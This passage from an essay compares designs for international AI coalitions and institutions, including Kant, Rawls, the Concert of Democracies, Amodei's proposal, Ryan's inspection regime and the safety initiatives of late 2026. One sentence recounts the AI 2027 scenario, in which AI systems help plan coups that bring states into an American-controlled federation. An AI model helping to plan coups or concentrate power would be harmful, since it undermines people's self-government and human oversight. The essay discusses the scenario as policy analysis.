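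$$15{,}931 \times 0.0006 \approx 10$$

disputes a year. Most would probably stop at threats, but each would need some way of ending.

### Rawls and decent peoples

The philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's league but did not require every member to be a republic. In *The Law of Peoples* (1993) and a 1999 book with the same title, he asked what rules peoples would choose if their representatives didn't know their own people's size or strength. Representatives of liberal democracies choose first. Representatives of what he called "decent hierarchical peoples" then consider the same rules, and Rawls argues they would accept them too. The rules protect the sovereignty of every people that respects a limited set of human rights.

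A decent hierarchical people may lack free elections, but it does not attack others, and its rulers consult the different groups in society and answer their objections. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country in which only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions can worship freely. He thought liberal states should tolerate such a country and should not even offer it subsidies to become more liberal. He would therefore have opposed Amodei's original offer of AI benefits in exchange for supporting the promotion of democracy, to the extent that the offer was meant to change countries like Kazanistan.

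If Rawls is right, peace does not require universal democracy, and a coalition could aim for an easier goal. His standard is still higher than the one Amodei set in June 2026, because a government could give up AI surveillance without consulting its people about anything. But Rawls makes non-aggression part of the definition of a decent people, so the definition can't show that real hierarchical governments would stay peaceful. His use of an imaginary country as an example suggests that a clear real case is hard to find.

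According to the philosopher Catherine Audard, some critics say Rawls tolerates too many limits on human rights, while others, including John Gray, say he applies a liberal Western model to the whole world. Kleingeld's objection is about peace. Rawls cites Kant when he rejects world government, but Kant was warning about one state swallowing the rest, not about a voluntary federation with a court. Without such a federation, it is unclear who would settle a serious disagreement between two of Rawls's peaceful peoples.

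### A Concert of Democracies

The most detailed modern proposal for a league of democracies came from G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who directed Princeton University's three-year project on American security strategy. In *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), they proposed a "Concert of Democracies" that would ratify the democratic peace. Members would promise never to use or plan to use force against each other. They would hold regular free elections, protect rights through independent courts, and accept a duty to protect their people from mass murder, ethnic cleansing and deliberate starvation.

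The Concert would choose its members by what they promised, so no government would have to certify another as democratic. This avoids arguments over admission but leaves nobody to check the promises. Ikenberry and Slaughter expected India to be a new partner, but V-Dem now classes India as an autocracy. Their draft charter has no procedure for expelling a member or for leaving. In January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark. If both countries had signed the charter, Denmark could have complained that the United States was breaking its first promise, but no court could have ruled on the complaint.

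The Concert also goes further than Kant's league. If the United Nations could not reform its Security Council, two-thirds of the Concert's members could authorize force without any member having a veto, for example to stop a government from massacring its own people. If all 87 of V-Dem's democracies joined, 58 could authorize force. If only the 31 liberal democracies joined, 21 governments representing less than 7 percent of the world's people could approve a war. Ikenberry and Slaughter would make members go to the UN first, but people in the target country might still reasonably question those 21 governments' right to approve a war.

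In 2008 Senator John McCain made a League of Democracies part of his presidential campaign. Ikenberry and Slaughter (2008), in *Democracies must work in concert*, acknowledged that critics feared such a group would undermine the UN and divide the great powers. Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy promotion and one of the most direct critics, argued in *An Unwanted League* (2008) that a country's form of government does not determine its foreign policy. India, Brazil and South Africa disagreed with Washington about military intervention, and some of Europe's oldest democracies had opposed the invasion of Iraq. The league would mean little without such countries, but including them would not resolve these disagreements.

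Carothers added that democracies need help from autocracies. At the time, Qatar had overseen talks on Lebanon, and Egypt was mediating between Palestinian factions. Pax Silica's reliance on Gulf energy and money suggests that democracies need such help with AI too.

Experience also counted against the league. The United States had created a similar body, the Community of Democracies, in 2000, and Carothers thought it had produced a lot of talk and little action. He blamed this on most of the democracies' unwillingness to challenge other countries' sovereignty, not on the few autocracies that had got in. Brookings' *Democracies in a League of Their Own*, whose author had worked with the Community, concluded that if democracies struggled to agree even on promoting democracy, they had little hope of cooperating on anything more ambitious.

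In *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008), Carothers recommended partnerships on particular issues rather than a league. He also wanted the next U.S. president to make clear that the country would not overthrow governments in the name of democracy, and to press friendly autocrats as well as hostile ones.

These objections have less force against an AI coalition that offers its members valuable goods, such as chips, which the Community of Democracies could not provide. A government that disagreed with Washington about intervention might still want advanced AI and help with cyberdefence. These benefits would give it a reason to stay in the coalition but not to support the coalition's policy towards China, so Carothers's point about diverging interests still applies to any joint attempt to spread democracy.

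### Who enforces, who can leave and who controls the AI

Amodei's proposal includes no common court or executive, so members would have to enforce the rules themselves, mostly by withholding chips and equipment. Each member's full authority over its own affairs implies a right to leave, though a country that left could be much worse off. It would keep the chips it had already installed, but without new ones its AI would soon fall behind that of its former partners, and it would lose their protection against other countries' AI.

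The American-led federation in *AI 2027* has much stronger enforcement, because superintelligent AI backs it. Its writers added that ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and they say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The federation leaves its members some self-government, so it is not quite Kant's universal monarchy. But many members join after coups that AI systems helped to plan, so the federation would fail Kleingeld's test of voluntary entry.

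| Design | Who may enter | Who enforces | Who can leave | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's league | States that choose to join | Nobody | Any member, since nobody can force it to stay | Did not arise |
| Concert of Democracies | States that make its promises | Members, by a two-thirds vote if UN reform fails | The charter doesn't say | Did not arise |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first, then states that meet its standards | Members, mainly by withholding chips | Any member, at a high price | Companies and the governments that regulate them |
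| Federation in *AI 2027* | Every state | AI under American control | Probably nobody | A committee of American executives and officials |

The last two columns are closely related. A right to leave protects members from a leading state that turns authoritarian, but it offers little protection if that state controls AI they can't do without. The coalition could make leaving easier by letting members run and control the best models on their own soil, but this would make theft and misuse more likely and reduce the coalition's power to enforce its rules. Kant's league avoids this problem only because its members have nothing to withhold from each other.

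### Institutions for rivals

Jordan Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, thinks a coalition of democracies is the wrong place to start. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) points out that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, and a coalition can't easily inspect countries it has excluded. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Developing countries are among those most exposed to biological and cyber attacks, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

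Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cover rivals as well as friends. He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would begin work on how to verify limits on frontier AI before the next big jump in capability.
- The countries most at risk would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
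- Designers of the inspections would draw on arms control between states that did not trust each other.
- A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems, and restrict them where necessary.

The nuclear record gives Ryan considerable support. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, so rivals can build such institutions. But membership spread slowly after the treaty came into force in 1970. China and France joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A universal institution therefore has the same problem with members leaving as a coalition does, and it may also need a smaller group of committed states to get started.

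Verification could be harder for AI than for uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with access to a model can copy it. Ryan acknowledges that inspection has been difficult in other fields, recalling that talks on verifying the biological weapons ban collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early. Inspecting advanced chips may work better than inspecting models, because large numbers of chips need buildings, power and cooling.

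Inspectors might not need to catch every violation. According to a podcast by Rodriguez and Cox, *Introducing Plan A*'s proposal for joint regulation with China assumes that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the projects inspectors could see. Its authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. One of them puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen, though they consider the alternatives worse.

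Ryan's institution would not require its members to hold elections, so it would not create a democratic peace. But it might reduce the danger from AI in a world with both democracies and autocracies, and any agreement in the next few years would have to work in such a world. The two designs can also coexist, since democracies could share chips and defend each other while accepting the same inspections as China.

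### What governments did in late 2026

The main initiatives of late 2026 were about safety, and none made democracy a condition of taking part. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose decisions matter most, did not sign.

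Britain is trying to reach both through the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

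Ensuring that humans keep control of AI is much harder than agreeing that they should. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the cooperation of the United States and China.

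Those two countries had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

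A binding agreement would probably require each side to let the other check its data centres. China would have little reason to allow this if it thought the coalition still planned to use its AI lead to change China's government. Kant addressed this case in his first preliminary article, where he called a treaty a mere cease-fire if one side secretly keeps a reason for a future war.
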